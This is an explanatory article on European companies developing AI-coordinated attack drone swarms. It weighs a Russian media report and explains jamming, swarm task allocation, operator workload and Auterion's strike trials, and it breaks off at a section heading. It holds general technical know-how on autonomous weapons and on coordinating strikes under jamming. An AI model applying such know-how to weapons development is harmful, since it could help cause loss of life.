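# European defense firms and autonomous AI drone swarms

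## The August 2026 report and the terms it uses

A drone is a vehicle with no one on board. The European Union's civil aviation rules, which the German arms-control publication CNTR Monitor cites, use the word only for aircraft. Armies also use it for boats and ground vehicles, though on its own it usually means an aircraft. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide a task among themselves.

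Drones have become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine, and each pilot still usually flies only one. *Stronger together*, a March 2026 article in The Economist, reports that a single drone can need a crew of up to six. Defense companies across Europe are therefore developing software that lets one person direct many drones at once. At a demonstration by one developer, Applied Intuition UK, the aim was described to the defense publisher Janes as a move from "one controller to one drone" to "one to many".

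In August 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti summarized a report that it attributed to the British newspaper The Times. The Vesti journalist Карпенко (2026) wrote in *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* that at least six European defense companies had successfully tested "swarm control" that lets one person control 18 drones at once. Карпенко also wrote that American military contractors had already shown autonomous networks of more than 100 drones, and that the Pentagon was working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500. The summary also includes one executive's forecast of 10,000 drones acting with full autonomy.

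### How far the report can be trusted

The summary is dated 10 August. About a dozen searches in English, Russian, Ukrainian and German did not turn up the Times original. Карпенко does not link to it, give its date or author, or name the six companies. The only defense company the summary mentions is Autonomous Teaming, a German firm whose head made the forecast of 10,000 drones, and Карпенко does not say whether it is one of the six. *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026), which reports a warning about swarms from the former CIA director David Petraeus, is a different article. It appeared in the Times's sister paper, The Sunday Times, on 5 September, almost four weeks after the summary.

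All the information about the six companies comes second-hand from an outlet owned by a government at war. The summary ends with a Russian deputy prime minister calling for Russia to stay a step ahead in drones that hunt other drones, and alarm about Western swarms supports that call. The American figures look plausible, though. A 2016 demonstration used 100 small drones, and MiGFlug's *500 Drones in a Shipping Container* (2026) describes a request by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for swarms of up to 500. (MiGFlug is a company blog and a weak source, but the number matches.) The summary is probably a fair account of a real article, but the two figures that matter most for Europe, six companies and 18 drones, have no other support.

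Even taken at face value, the sentence about the six companies is ambiguous. It could mean six separate trials with 18 drones each, trials of different sizes with at most 18 drones, or one joint trial involving all six companies. It is also unclear whether the drones flew outdoors or in a simulator, and what counted as success.

Vesti's headline is stronger, translating roughly as "Swarms of autonomous drones with AI could soon become a mass weapon". The Russian phrase for "mass weapon" means a weapon that armies use in large numbers, not a weapon of mass destruction, for which Russian has a separate term. There is no sign that the phrase comes from The Times. The subheading, which does cite the newspaper, contains only the milder claim that swarms could change the course of fighting.

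### One operator with many drones, or a swarm

According to the summary, the companies tested control of the drones by one person. This is separate from whether the drones also worked together, but writers on the subject use "swarm" for both. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, distinguishes between the two in the July 2026 RUSI commentary *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*.

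Tollast considers most current technology "single operator, multi-platform", meaning that one person directs several drones through software, whether or not the drones coordinate among themselves. Tollast contrasts this with "groups of collectively intelligent drones that autonomously react to new situations", much as a search party closes the gap when one member drops out, without asking anyone for instructions.

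Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described to The Cipher Brief how the second kind would work in combat. If a swarm discovered air defenses on its way to a target, it would change its plan without a person's order, sending some drones ahead to draw fire so the rest could fly through the gap this opened.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. In a 2026 British army experiment on Salisbury Plain in England, soldiers sent drones to search an area, and software divided the ground among them. A soldier who took part told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that this was "pretty simple AI software". The drones shared out a task, which the self-checkout tills don't do, but this falls far short of Pettyjohn's scenario. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer goes further by letting one drone take over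 the role of another that fails or loses power, according to Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets mark the future*.

LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026) defines a swarm by its drones' ability to cooperate, not by their number. The Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies a route that its crew uploads before launch. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* mentions the label "rudimentary swarm" for a hundred Shaheds in the air together, and The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* calls Russian raids with 300 or even 400 drones swarms. If the drones only follow their own routes, such a raid is a large salvo and not a swarm in the sense of drones that divide up a task. Tollast notes that the Chinese drone light shows that observers sometimes take for a preview of war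 over Taiwan are entirely pre-programmed, so they are not swarms in this sense either.

Tollast cites a 2007 study that predicted a person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. But in 2015 researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station, and Tollast puts the number possible today at 100, so the figure of 18 looks modest. If the European trials were an advance, the advance was in what the drones did without help or the conditions in which they did it, and the summary describes neither.

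The loose vocabulary also explains much of the apparent disagreement over whether Ukraine uses swarms. Fink and Westlake (2026) wrote in *NATO Drones*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis in September, that "Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems." Two months earlier, Tollast had written that nobody had used swarms on Ukraine's battlefields on any meaningful scale, and they can both be right. *Stronger together* describes several Ukrainian suppliers that deploy swarming systems on a small scale, including Sine Engineering of Lviv. Drones using its Pasika system navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator gives them targets. Pasika easily qualifies as a swarm system in Fink and Westlake's sense. By Tollast's stricter standard, it is closer to one operator with many drones, because a person still decides what happens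 next.

### The steps of a strike

Most of the other terms in this field name steps in an attack, and a demonstration on a Maryland farm shows several of those steps in order. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson watched it in the summer of 2026, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells her account in Ukrainian. Auterion, which makes onboard computers and software for drones, hosted the demonstration. An operator launched five small drones toward a working British Cold War tank, enlarged the lead drone's camera picture on a handheld screen, and marked five patches of the tank. The operator then flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 meters without further input, each locked on to its own patch, and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges in place of explosives.

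The program behind such a screen is command software, which operators use to give drones their tasks, see their data and approve strikes. The press of the button was the human authorization, a person's approval of a strike before it happens. The drone then used terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers it to the approved target in the last stretch of flight.

In Maryland, the operator found the tank. Target recognition software would do part of that work by identifying objects such as vehicles in the camera image, much as a phone's photo app can find every picture with a dog in it.

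Autonomy is the share of a task that a machine does without a person's input. Cruise control has some autonomy, since it manages a car's speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The task needs to be specified, because a drone can have a lot of autonomy in flight and none in choosing what to hit. For example, the defense news site Army Recognition describes Auterion's onboard computer, Skynode, as capable of "fully autonomous flight", and says in the same passage that it guides drones toward a target the operator has selected.

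An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments still dispute the legal status of these systems. A mousetrap is a simple example. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports a more advanced example from Sweden, in which a drone chose a target and bombed it but relied on a map that a person had drawn beforehand. People still set limits in that case, but earlier and in more general terms than the operator in Maryland did.

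Three types of drone or missile come up often. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using video from its camera. Military versions often carry explosives. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can wait over an area before flying into a target. An interceptor is a missile or drone built to destroy drones in flight.

### Why jamming created a demand for autonomy

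An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that sends the camera picture back. Many drones also find their position by satellite. Jamming blocks these signals with radio noise on the same frequencies. The pilot's screen goes blank, or the drone can no longer determine its position, and the attack usually fails. In Ukraine this has become what Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, calls an "intense cat-and-mouse game", in which drone crews look for momentary gaps in the other side's jamming.

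Some crews avoid jamming by flying drones that unspool a thin optical fiber behind them, which radio noise does not affect. The other way is to have the drone do part of the pilot's work. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, told The National (2026) that when jammers cut the video, a human pilot loses the target, whereas a drone that steers itself still hits it. Meier added that a human operator still "decides the endpoint and the target". Auterion sells this equipment, so Meier is not a neutral source, but the reasoning applies to any maker's drone.

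Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a covert attack in June 2025 in which 117 drones attacked Russian strategic bombers, supports the same conclusion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that AI had probably been critical in training the drones' software. Defense News (2025) reported that this software could guide a drone to its target if the connection with the operator failed.

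Jamming is an even bigger problem for a group, because drones that coordinate by radio have more links to lose. Army Recognition concludes that swarm tactics become credible at scale only if each aircraft can keep flying and carry out its task under jamming. The Pentagon has asked industry for decentralized control, so that the loss of one system does not stop the others, and for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

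Jamming requires drones to navigate and make the final approach on their own, not to choose their own targets. A person can still choose the target, but has to do so earlier, before the link fails. If a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted tank after the video feed cuts out, the operator cannot see it or call off the strike.

### Developed, tested, used in mass

The evidence is very different for three easily confused claims about European swarms: that companies are developing them, that companies have tested them, and that swarms could soon be used as weapons in large numbers.

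Development is clearly under way. More than 230 defense start-ups founded since 2022 have focused on drones, according to RUSI's *Swarming Software’s Defence Industrial Implications*. However, an announcement does not always mean that something has flown. When the German company Helsing and the Danish software firm Systematic announced a partnership to control drone swarms, they described only what their combined products would allow.

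Tests have taken place too. Because the names of the six companies are missing, the claim about them can only be checked indirectly, against European firms and trials with a public record:

- Auterion (2025) announced a strike demonstration in Munich with eight FPV drones and two fixed-wing drones. The company has its American base in Virginia, but the trial was a European one.
- Saab of Sweden released a video of ten quadcopters over snowy forests, as Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, reported.
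- British companies flew eight drones in Wales that searched for a mock armored column and attacked after a person gave permission, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which cites The Telegraph.
- Thales of France has begun flight trials of a system for drones that work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.
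- Airbus (2026) flew drones as an autonomous team in front of the public at a European air show.
- The German companies Stark and Quantum Systems combined strike and reconnaissance drones in a German army exercise, which Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions* covers.

Nothing links any of these companies to the unnamed six. The trials make the summary's central claim believable, since several European firms have flown groups of drones under software control, but they do not confirm its number. The Munich, Sweden and Wales trials involved ten, ten and eight drones, and Auterion's announcement refers to "human operators" in the plural.

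The third claim is the weakest. Russia's raids with hundreds of Shaheds show that an army can use drones in mass with little or no coordination among them, while the European trials have shown coordination only on a small scale. A "mass weapon" in Vesti's sense would need both mass and coordination, along with defenses that cannot stop it, governments that order it and factories that can build it in quantity. Less than three months before Vesti's headline, BAE Systems, a large manufacturer, wrote in *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) that drone swarms "are a long way from being deployed in reality". BAE had some reason to stress the gap because it was promoting its own answer to the problem, but it also had little to gain from making a product it hopes to sell sound remote.

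## How one person directs many drones

A pilot who steers a drone by hand has little attention to spare for a second one. US civil aviation rules reflect this limit by barring one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations. Directing 18 drones therefore means leaving most of the work to software.

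*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) describes drone control as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next follows a route and avoids forbidden areas, and the outermost covers the mission, such as where to look and what to strike. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so software has to take over the inner loops first. Autopilots have long handled the innermost loop. Most current research concerns the other two and what happens to them when the radio fails.

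### Navigation without satellites

Without satellite signals, a drone has to estimate its position from its own sensors. The simplest method is to add up every movement since the last known position. Small errors accumulate, so if the estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone is 100 meters off after 10 kilometers. A camera can reduce the drift. The drone can calculate its speed from how fast the ground moves through the picture, and find its position by matching the picture to a stored map.

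Position errors matter more for a group than for a single drone. If two drones search neighboring strips and each is 100 meters off in the direction away from the other, they leave a gap 200 meters wide, and both report their strip as searched.

*GURU* cites a DARPA program called CODE, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with satellite navigation unavailable and communications offline. Cooperation without satellites is still an open problem for small, cheap drones. In March 2026, *Stronger together* listed navigation without GPS among the next challenges for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that works on this kind of autonomy.

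### Radio links and flocking rules

Drones that fly close together need to exchange at least their positions, and usually their tasks as well. One option is to link every drone to every other, which takes n(n−1)/2 links for n drones. A group of 18 needs 153 links, and a group of 500 needs 124,750. The larger group has about 28 times as many drones but needs about 815 times as many links.

Radio reduces the communication load within a swarm a little, because one broadcast can reach many drones at once. But drones that share a channel have to take turns transmitting, and each one still has to process messages from all the others.

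Central control needs far fewer links. If every drone exchanges data only with a ground station, 500 drones need 500 links, and the station's computer receives data from the whole swarm. But a jammer that cuts off the station stops all coordination at once, and any drone that flies behind a hill drops out of the group.

The remaining option is for each drone to react only to its neighbors. The classic demonstration comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to show a flock of birds on screen without scripting every bird's path, so each simulated bird followed three rules, with the earlier ones taking precedence:

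1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Try to match their speed and heading.
3. Try to stay close to them.

A convincing flock emerged with no leader and no overall plan. Reynolds argued that real animals must rely on something similar. Schools of migrating herring can be 17 miles long and contain millions of fish, and natural flocks never seem to become full. An animal that had to keep track of every other member would be overloaded, whereas one that watches its two or three nearest neighbors does the same amount of work in a group of any size. (Reynolds's own program did not have this advantage. It compared every bird with every other, so doubling the flock quadrupled the computation.)

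If each drone keeps in contact with six neighbors, 500 drones need about 1,500 links, compared with 124,750 if every drone contacted every other. But no single drone has the full picture, information takes several hops to cross the group, and the behavior of the whole becomes harder to predict. Reynolds enjoyed this unpredictability in his simulations, though he admitted he enjoyed it less as deadlines approached, and an army would presumably tolerate it less than he did.

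Small groups can already fly this way. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of the field, describes EGO-Swarm, a research system whose quadcopters fly through cluttered surroundings using local planning, collision avoidance and limited data exchange. In war, networking still limits swarms. *Stronger together* reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because mesh networks, in which drones pass on one another's data, are hard to scale. Tollast, in the RUSI commentary, is more optimistic, writing that better software has dealt with the signal collisions that once made such tactics look too difficult. The disagreement is probably smaller than it seems, since Tollast is mainly discussing one operator with many drones, which requires less communication among the drones.

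### Dividing the work

Reynolds's rules keep a group together, but they do not determine which drone should look behind which hill. Take two drones and two areas to search, with these flight times:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Drone B | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

Sending drone A to area 2 and drone B to area 1 takes 3 + 3 = 6 minutes of flying. Choosing the shortest flight first would send A to area 1 in 2 minutes but leave B with a 9-minute flight to area 2, for a total of 11 minutes. Because both drones fly at the same time, the 6-minute plan shortens the wait for the last arrival even more, from 9 minutes to 3.

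Many swarm systems divide tasks by auction. The software on each drone calculates a bid for every area, with higher bids for shorter flights. Each drone claims an area where its bid beats the best one it has received so far, then broadcasts the claim. If it later receives a higher bid for that area, it drops the claim and bids on another. The drones need to share only their best bids, and no central computer is involved.

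The simplest form of auction, however, gives the worse result in the example. Both drones bid on area 1, A wins with a flight time of 2 minutes against B's 3, and B has to take area 2, for a total of 11 minutes. More elaborate auctions let drones bid on whole sequences of tasks. The Hungarian method instead finds the complete assignment with the shortest total flight time, 6 minutes here, but it needs the whole table of flight times. If each drone runs the calculation separately, they all need the same table, or they may reach different answers.

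A group can also divide targets without radio. According to *Stronger together*, Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colors, which set their order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over its target. Jamming cannot interrupt this arrangement, but in poor visibility a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and put the drones behind it out of order too.

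### When messages do not arrive

Two studies from September 2026 measured how well methods of dividing tasks among robots work when communication is poor. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods in 112,500 simulated missions. Four robots had to visit ten known places on a 19-by-19 grid while the simulator dropped messages at random, in bursts, or depending on distance.

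Robots that kept revising their plans as they moved coped well with poor communication. When 40 percent of messages were lost at random, the longest route grew by only 11 to 13 percent under the two methods that did best on that measure. Across all the conditions with poor communication, the longest route under a simple auction was only about 5 percent longer than under a version of the Hungarian method, although the auction used two and a half times as many messages.

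Agreeing on a full plan before setting off was much more fragile. An auction for sequences of tasks produced a stable plan in 98 of 100 attempts with perfect communication, but in 9 with half the messages lost. The Hungarian version succeeded in all 100, but its robots did not need to exchange messages, because each started with the same list of places and starting positions and calculated the same answer on its own.

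Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated a harsher case, in which 6 to 16 drones delivered medicine and food across an area of 10 by 10 kilometers but could communicate only within 250 meters of each other. In a typical run with ten drones, pairs of drones met about 15 times, for a median of 12 seconds. Drones that fixed their plan at the start completed only about 60 percent of the deliveries that could be made in time. Under Liu and Zhang's method, drones replan after events such as finishing a delivery or meeting another drone, prefer tasks in their own part of the map, and do not abandon a delivery in its final stage. These drones completed about 80 percent, a few points below what two standard methods achieved with unbroken contact.

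Most of the improvement came from replanning. Running an older method continuously, with its bidding rules unchanged, added about 12 percentage points, and Liu and Zhang's refinements added another 7. But a much cruder scheme matched the older method by giving each drone the tasks nearest its starting point, without bidding, and letting idle drones pick up urgent tasks elsewhere. The most ambitious planner did worst. It completed up to 92 percent of tasks with full communication but only 17 percent in the largest group without it, because it relied on complete information that no drone had.

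For a swarm under jamming, this suggests that a sensible default, such as assigning each drone a sector, may work as well as sophisticated negotiation. The evidence is limited because neither simulation included an enemy jammer or the loss of a drone. Both also gave every robot the full list of tasks in advance, which isn't possible when the task is to find hidden vehicles.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) deals with drones that drop out without warning. In its method, which is modelled on the evaporating scent trails of ants, a drone's claim to a place in the formation fades with time, so a crashed drone does not hold its place forever.

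### Recognizing targets

Target recognition reduces the operator's work and the amount of data the drone must send by radio. High-definition video needs a strong connection, and Tollast notes that the connection can suddenly degrade after a few kilometers. Software on the drone can examine the picture, so that the drone sends only a short message giving the object's type, its position and how certain the match is. Tollast dates an important advance to 2015, when a method called YOLO ("You Only Look Once") more than doubled the speed of object recognition.

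The software still makes mistakes, which have legal consequences when the drone is armed. Groups of drones can also miscount targets. Two drones may report the same tank from different sides, and if their position estimates are 100 meters apart, the operator's map shows two tanks. The swarm may then send twice as many drones as it needs. An operator may also make the opposite mistake, merging two real tanks into one and leaving the second alone.

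Some field trials have avoided the recognition problem. DARPA's OFFSET program, which tested swarms of ground and air robots at US Army urban training sites, used printed tags to represent enemies, civilians and explosives. A camera can read these tags much as a phone reads a QR code. This was a reasonable way to test coordination, but the trials provide little evidence of whether a swarm could find a camouflaged vehicle.

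### The operator's screen

The most direct way to display 18 drones is to show a camera window and a data panel for each, plus a map. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, explains that this works badly because the operator has to combine separate views into one picture and mentally rotate each view to work out which way the drone is facing.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes OFFSET, in which the commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked at a three-dimensional model of the site. Icons showed each robot's battery level, radio connection and current task. To have a building watched, the commander selected the building and a "tactic", and a central program called the dispatcher picked suitable robots nearby. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take its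 place automatically. In an account published by Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

How many drones one person can handle depends on how often each one needs help. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, put this into a formula:

number of drones = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

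Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on it at each turn. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", since much of the work is mental and hard to time.)

Suppose an operator gives each drone 20 seconds of attention in turn. With 18 drones, each one goes unattended for 17 × 20 = 340 seconds, or almost six minutes, between turns. With 100 drones, the gap would be 33 minutes, longer than many small drones can stay in the air.

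Software can raise the neglect time by improving navigation. It can also reduce the interaction time per drone by letting the operator command groups, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out. If the operator directs the 18 drones as three groups of six, and an order to a group still takes 20 seconds, each group has to operate unattended for only 40 seconds.

The formula leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make it overestimate how many drones one person can direct. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue that predictions also need to include waiting times. Slides from an MIT course list three kinds: the time to understand and solve a problem, the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others, and the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. If an operator takes 10 seconds to notice a problem and 20 seconds to solve it, a neglect time of 340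 seconds allows for 12 drones instead of 18.

Several drones can also need the operator's attention at once. If three find possible targets at the same moment, the operator doesn't look at the third for 40 seconds. A truck traveling at 50 kilometers an hour covers more than half a kilometer in that time. A swarm strike is meant to bring many drones to their targets at once, so the operator is busiest when mistakes do the most harm.

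Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge further gaps. Interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Operators who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. Extra robots are sometimes useless, as when ten search for two targets. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) concludes that a universal limit is impractical to define, because it depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behavior.

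The formula also does not measure the quality of the operator's attention. Cummings and colleagues compared simulated experiments and found that people handled about four or five vehicles when software proposed actions and waited for approval. They handled 8 to 12 only when the software could act unless the person objected in time, or when it did even more of the work alone. But relying more on the software can make operators less likely to catch its mistakes. In one experiment, operators had become so used to correct proposals that they approved strikes on things that were not targets. Cummings and colleagues also point to the US Patriot air defense system, which shot down a British and an American jet during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators did not veto the computer's decision in the roughly 15 seconds they had.

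### From five vehicles to a hundred

The first experiments that researchers called swarms included trials at MIT in 2006, which Tollast says took weeks to plan and used only a few drones. The drones cooperated to some extent as they scanned an area, but a computer on the ground supplied their data because they could not carry enough processing power. Much of the interest at the time came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where drones might have spotted roadside bombs ahead of convoys.

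The 2007 study that Tollast cites for a limit of five vehicles is probably by Cummings and colleagues. If so, the phrase "even with perfect autonomous systems" overstates the result. The limit of five came from a simulated attack on air defenses, using drones with a particular level of automation that still needed a lot of help. Performance was best with two to four drones. In another simulation in the same paper, one person managed 12 cruise missiles that largely flew themselves.

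In August 2015, the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones at once at Camp Roberts in California. Its previous record, set five weeks earlier, was 30. The U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) says there were two operators, although Tollast mentions one ground control station. The drones flew in two groups of 25, exchanged information by radio and carried out simple maneuvers in which some followed others.

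Small, powerful computers became available at about the same time. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. According to the US Department of Defense, the drones made collective decisions and adapted their formation in flight. Naval Today's *US Navy F/A-18s release drone swarms in technology demonstration* reported that William Roper, who headed the office behind the test, called them "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". The phrase means that the drones shared the decision-making instead of relying on one central computer.

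The best evidence on how many robots one person can direct comes from OFFSET's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams and colleagues tracked the workload of two trained commanders, who worked in shifts, and concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 ground and air robots. About 390 of the 12,181 workload estimates (3.2 percent) were above the overload threshold, but the commanders still completed their missions.

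This suggests that one person could readily direct 18 drones, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers were part of the team that had built the system, and the printed tags made targets easy to identify. The central dispatcher coordinated the robots over a mobile phone network, and they lost contact whenever something blocked their line of sight to the base station. The design also assumed the commander would have fast, reliable data links, which would be hard to count on in a battlefield with jammers.

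## Auterion's mixed swarm of several makers' drones

One team built the system that coordinated OFFSET's robots, but an army that buys drones from several companies has a harder job because each model may come with its own autopilot, message format and control screen. Drones can't divide a task if they can't read each other's messages. Auterion, which hosted the tank demonstration in Maryland, tries to solve this by putting the same software on every drone.

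Auterion's operating system, AuterionOS, runs on the company's Skynode computer, which manufacturers can bolt onto an existing drone. It is often compared to Android, which runs on phones from many makers (Lunden, 2026, *Airlogix and Auterion bag $300M AI-guided heavy strike drone deal*). Nemyx, the swarm software Auterion launched in September 2025, runs on AuterionOS. It keeps drones in formation, prevents collisions and coordinates attacks.

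Most of Auterion's known business in Ukraine involves drones that use AuterionOS without Nemyx. Rozouvan (2026) reported in July, in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, that Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall had begun delivering 50,000 FPV drones with terminal guidance like that shown in Maryland. In *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry*, Auterion's chief executive, Meier, says the company has also delivered 33,000 kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, which works out at about $1,500 each.

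To coordinate different types of drone, the software needs a shared message format and data on each model's speed, endurance and whether it carries a warhead or only a camera. Suppose an FPV drone flies at 60 kilometers an hour and a fixed-wing drone at 120, and both are 4 kilometers from a target. The FPV drone needs four minutes to get there and the fixed-wing drone needs two, so the fixed-wing drone has to circle for two minutes if they are to strike together. Auterion has not explained in its announcements whether Nemyx divides the work by auction, through a central computer or in some other way, so it is hard to judge how well the swarm would work if messages were lost.

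### How European the company is

Lorenz Meier, who is German, founded Auterion in Switzerland. The company now has about 300 employees, with headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, and a European hub in Munich, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026). Journalists have called it German-American, Swiss-American or German.

Whether Auterion counts as a European defense company therefore depends on who draws up the list. Its founder, Munich office and German production lines are reasons to include it, despite its headquarters in Virginia. For a European government, it matters more in practice whether it could use and export the weapons without asking Washington. Even if the weapons are made in Germany, American export rules may apply to their software because the company is based in the United States.

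### Ten drones in Munich

The Munich demonstration that Auterion announced in December 2025 combined eight FPV drones with two fixed-wing drones from three manufacturers. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that one manufacturer was DeltaQuad of the Netherlands and the others were a German and a Ukrainian company that Auterion did not name. The fixed-wing drones scouted, and the FPV drones attacked at low altitude, using their cameras to steer the final approach.

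Auterion was vague about who chose the targets. It described the swarm as "guided by human operators", and Meier said that software does the hard work "while humans make the decisions". This suggests that people approved the strikes. But Auterion also wrote that the swarm carried out the whole sequence of finding, tracking and striking. It did not say whether the operators picked each target themselves or confirmed targets that the software had found. Nor did it say how many operators there were or whether one approval covered several strikes.

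Auterion described the audience only as "government customers". It did not mention any jamming or say how many targets there were, whether any drone missed or how often the team had rehearsed. These omissions matter because a company showing its product to buyers has good reason to choose favorable conditions. Meier told Janes that all the FPV drones carried payloads, which could mean explosives or dummy weights.

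Auterion called the event a world first. The mix of manufacturers was new, but the company had already flown larger groups. At a US military exercise in Hawaii a month earlier, Nemyx had coordinated at least 20 drones, all of them small Kestrel quadcopters. Meier has also mentioned a swarm of 22 with the US Marine Corps. Both numbers are above the 18 in the Vesti summary, but these were American trials, so they do not confirm a claim about tests by European companies. Meier says the design can support hundreds of drones, which may be true, but the flights Auterion has described involved far fewer.

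### Three live warheads in Florida

On 13 January 2026, one operator simultaneously directed three drones against three targets at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. The drones carried explosively formed penetrators, warheads whose blast shapes a metal plate into an armor-piercing slug. *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026) described the event as the first live-fire test of Auterion's product.

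The division of labor between operator and software is clearer here than in Munich. According to Auterion (2026), the operator assigned the targets and authorized the strikes, and the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and terminal guidance. It is unclear whether the operator approved the three strikes one by one or all at once. In Maryland that summer, one button press sent five drones into a tank.

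It is also unclear who the operator was. Auterion's website says that members of four US armed services "observed" the test, but Autonomy Global's copy of the same announcement, *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), says they "conducted" it. The test would show much more about the software if the operator was a soldier with a few days' training rather than one of the engineers who wrote it. Meier's slogan for the event, "One soldier. Three targets. One coordinated strike", is weak evidence that the operator was a soldier.

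In 2007, Cummings and colleagues already thought one person could manage more than the three drones used in Florida. The advance there was the use of real warheads.

Auterion described the setting as "contested" but did not give details of jamming or say whether the targets moved or how many attempts had come before. Without the number of attempts, the three hits out of three in Florida are weak evidence of reliability. Even if each drone hit its target only 80 percent of the time, all three would hit in about half of all attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), assuming independent results.

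Meier's argument for such weapons is that the United States, Britain and Germany lack Ukraine's large pool of trained FPV pilots and, as Meier told Biggs, could not realistically train 10,000 of their own. Auterion wanted to let a commander fire drones in large numbers from launchers placed in advance, but Meier admitted that the software to coordinate this "right now does not exist".

### The Airlogix drones

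In February 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian drone maker Airlogix founded a joint venture to build strike drones in Germany. Airlogix supplies the airframes and Auterion the software. In April, Auterion (2026) announced the venture's first contract, under which Germany pays for thousands of drones for Ukraine. The German army is not buying any at this stage.

The order covers two models. The Seth-X has X-shaped wings and a medium range, and Ukrainian forces already use it against Russian troops. The larger Anubis has a delta wing and can fly up to 1,500 kilometers with a 40-kilogram payload, according to Großwald's *Auterion Airlogix Starts Series Production of Seth-X and Anubis Strike Drones*.

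By 3 September, the venture had finished its first drones near Munich and begun deliveries. The order is for more than 5,000 drones, and dpa-AFX reported that it should be complete by mid-2027, which would take roughly 500 a month. Trade press reports of the companies' September announcement did not include the number delivered so far. Industry sources put the order's value at about €300 million, or at most around €60,000 per drone, but Großwald notes that neither the company nor the ministry has confirmed the figure.

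These drones are not yet a swarm. An Auterion representative told Janes in April that they would be able to use Nemyx (Rozouvan, 2026, *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*). In September, when deliveries had begun, Linnemann (2026, *DE*) still described swarm coordination as a future extension, and Lunden wrote only of the "potential" for it. For now, Ukraine is getting long-range drones that can navigate without satellites and steer their own final approach.

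Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* reports that Auterion is prepared to add Nemyx to the Skynode computers it supplies to Ukraine. If it does, an update could quickly bring swarm coordination to tens of thousands of existing drones. Neither the Munich nor the Florida announcement provides evidence on whether the drones' radios could carry the extra messages under jamming. Swarmer's software, by contrast, has already been used in combat.

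The companies say that a human operator designates every target and that the software takes over only afterward. Jamming already forces operators to decide early, and with a long-range drone, hours can pass between the decision and the strike. At an assumed 200 kilometers an hour, an Anubis would need seven and a half hours to fly 1,500 kilometers. A column of trucks would probably have moved by then, unlike a fuel depot.

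### Open and closed software

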